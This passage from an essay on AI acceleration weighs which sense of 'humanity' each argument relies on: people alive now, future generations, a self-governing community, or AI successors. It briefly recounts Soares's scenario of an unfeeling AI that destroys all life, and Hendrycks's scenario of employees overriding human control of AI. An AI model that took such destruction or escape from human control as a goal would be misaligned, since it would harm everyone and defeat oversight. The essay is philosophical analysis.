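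Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that feels nothing, burns every living thing for fuel, and then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is left to watch. If haste leads to a future like that, then *v* in Barnett's comparison is close to zero and the case for delay regains nearly all its strength.

Barnett would say that they have assumed the worst about AI's values, and they are far more confident than the evidence justifies. But their conclusion doesn't depend on that confidence. Anyone who counts AI minds equally must consider Bostrom's billions of years, so spending a decade finding out whether those minds are conscious, and what makes their lives go well, loses almost nothing. Sutton should want these answers before he welcomes AI successors, because without them people could fill the galaxies with machines that feel nothing, or with machines in pain, and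 be unable to undo it.

Of the four groups that "humanity" could mean, only the people alive now stand to lose much from a delay of a few years. But a permanent ban would also prevent any good lives that AI minds might have had. People might also mistreat conscious AIs during a delay, though speeding up AI development would not obviously prevent that.

### The humanity each charge needs

When Andreessen says that slowing AI abandons people the technology could save, "humanity" has to mean people alive now, especially the sick. He cannot strengthen this accusation by including the trillions who might live later, because their interests favour safety over speed. An accelerationist who accuses his opponents of abandoning cancer patients and then appeals to humanity's future among the stars has switched to arguing for a different group of people.

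Coxon's charge that AI companies are gambling with our lives also holds if humanity means only the people alive now. Including later generations raises the stakes enormously, but they cannot have relied on anything Anthropic promised in 2026.

Thiel's and Vance's arguments depend on "humanity" meaning a community that governs itself. If everyone lived to 150 but three officials decided what anybody could build, people would have lost something they were entitled to keep, even though counting lives would not reveal the loss. Hendrycks relies on the same meaning when he imagines employees overruling a vote to keep AI under human control, and he adds Williams's idea of loyalty to the species.

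The charge that caution betrays our successors depends on the widest sense of "humanity", which includes AI minds because they carry on what people value. At present this charge is the hardest to sustain, because nobody can betray a mind that does not exist. That could change if companies build AIs that can rely on promises, and then make promises to them.
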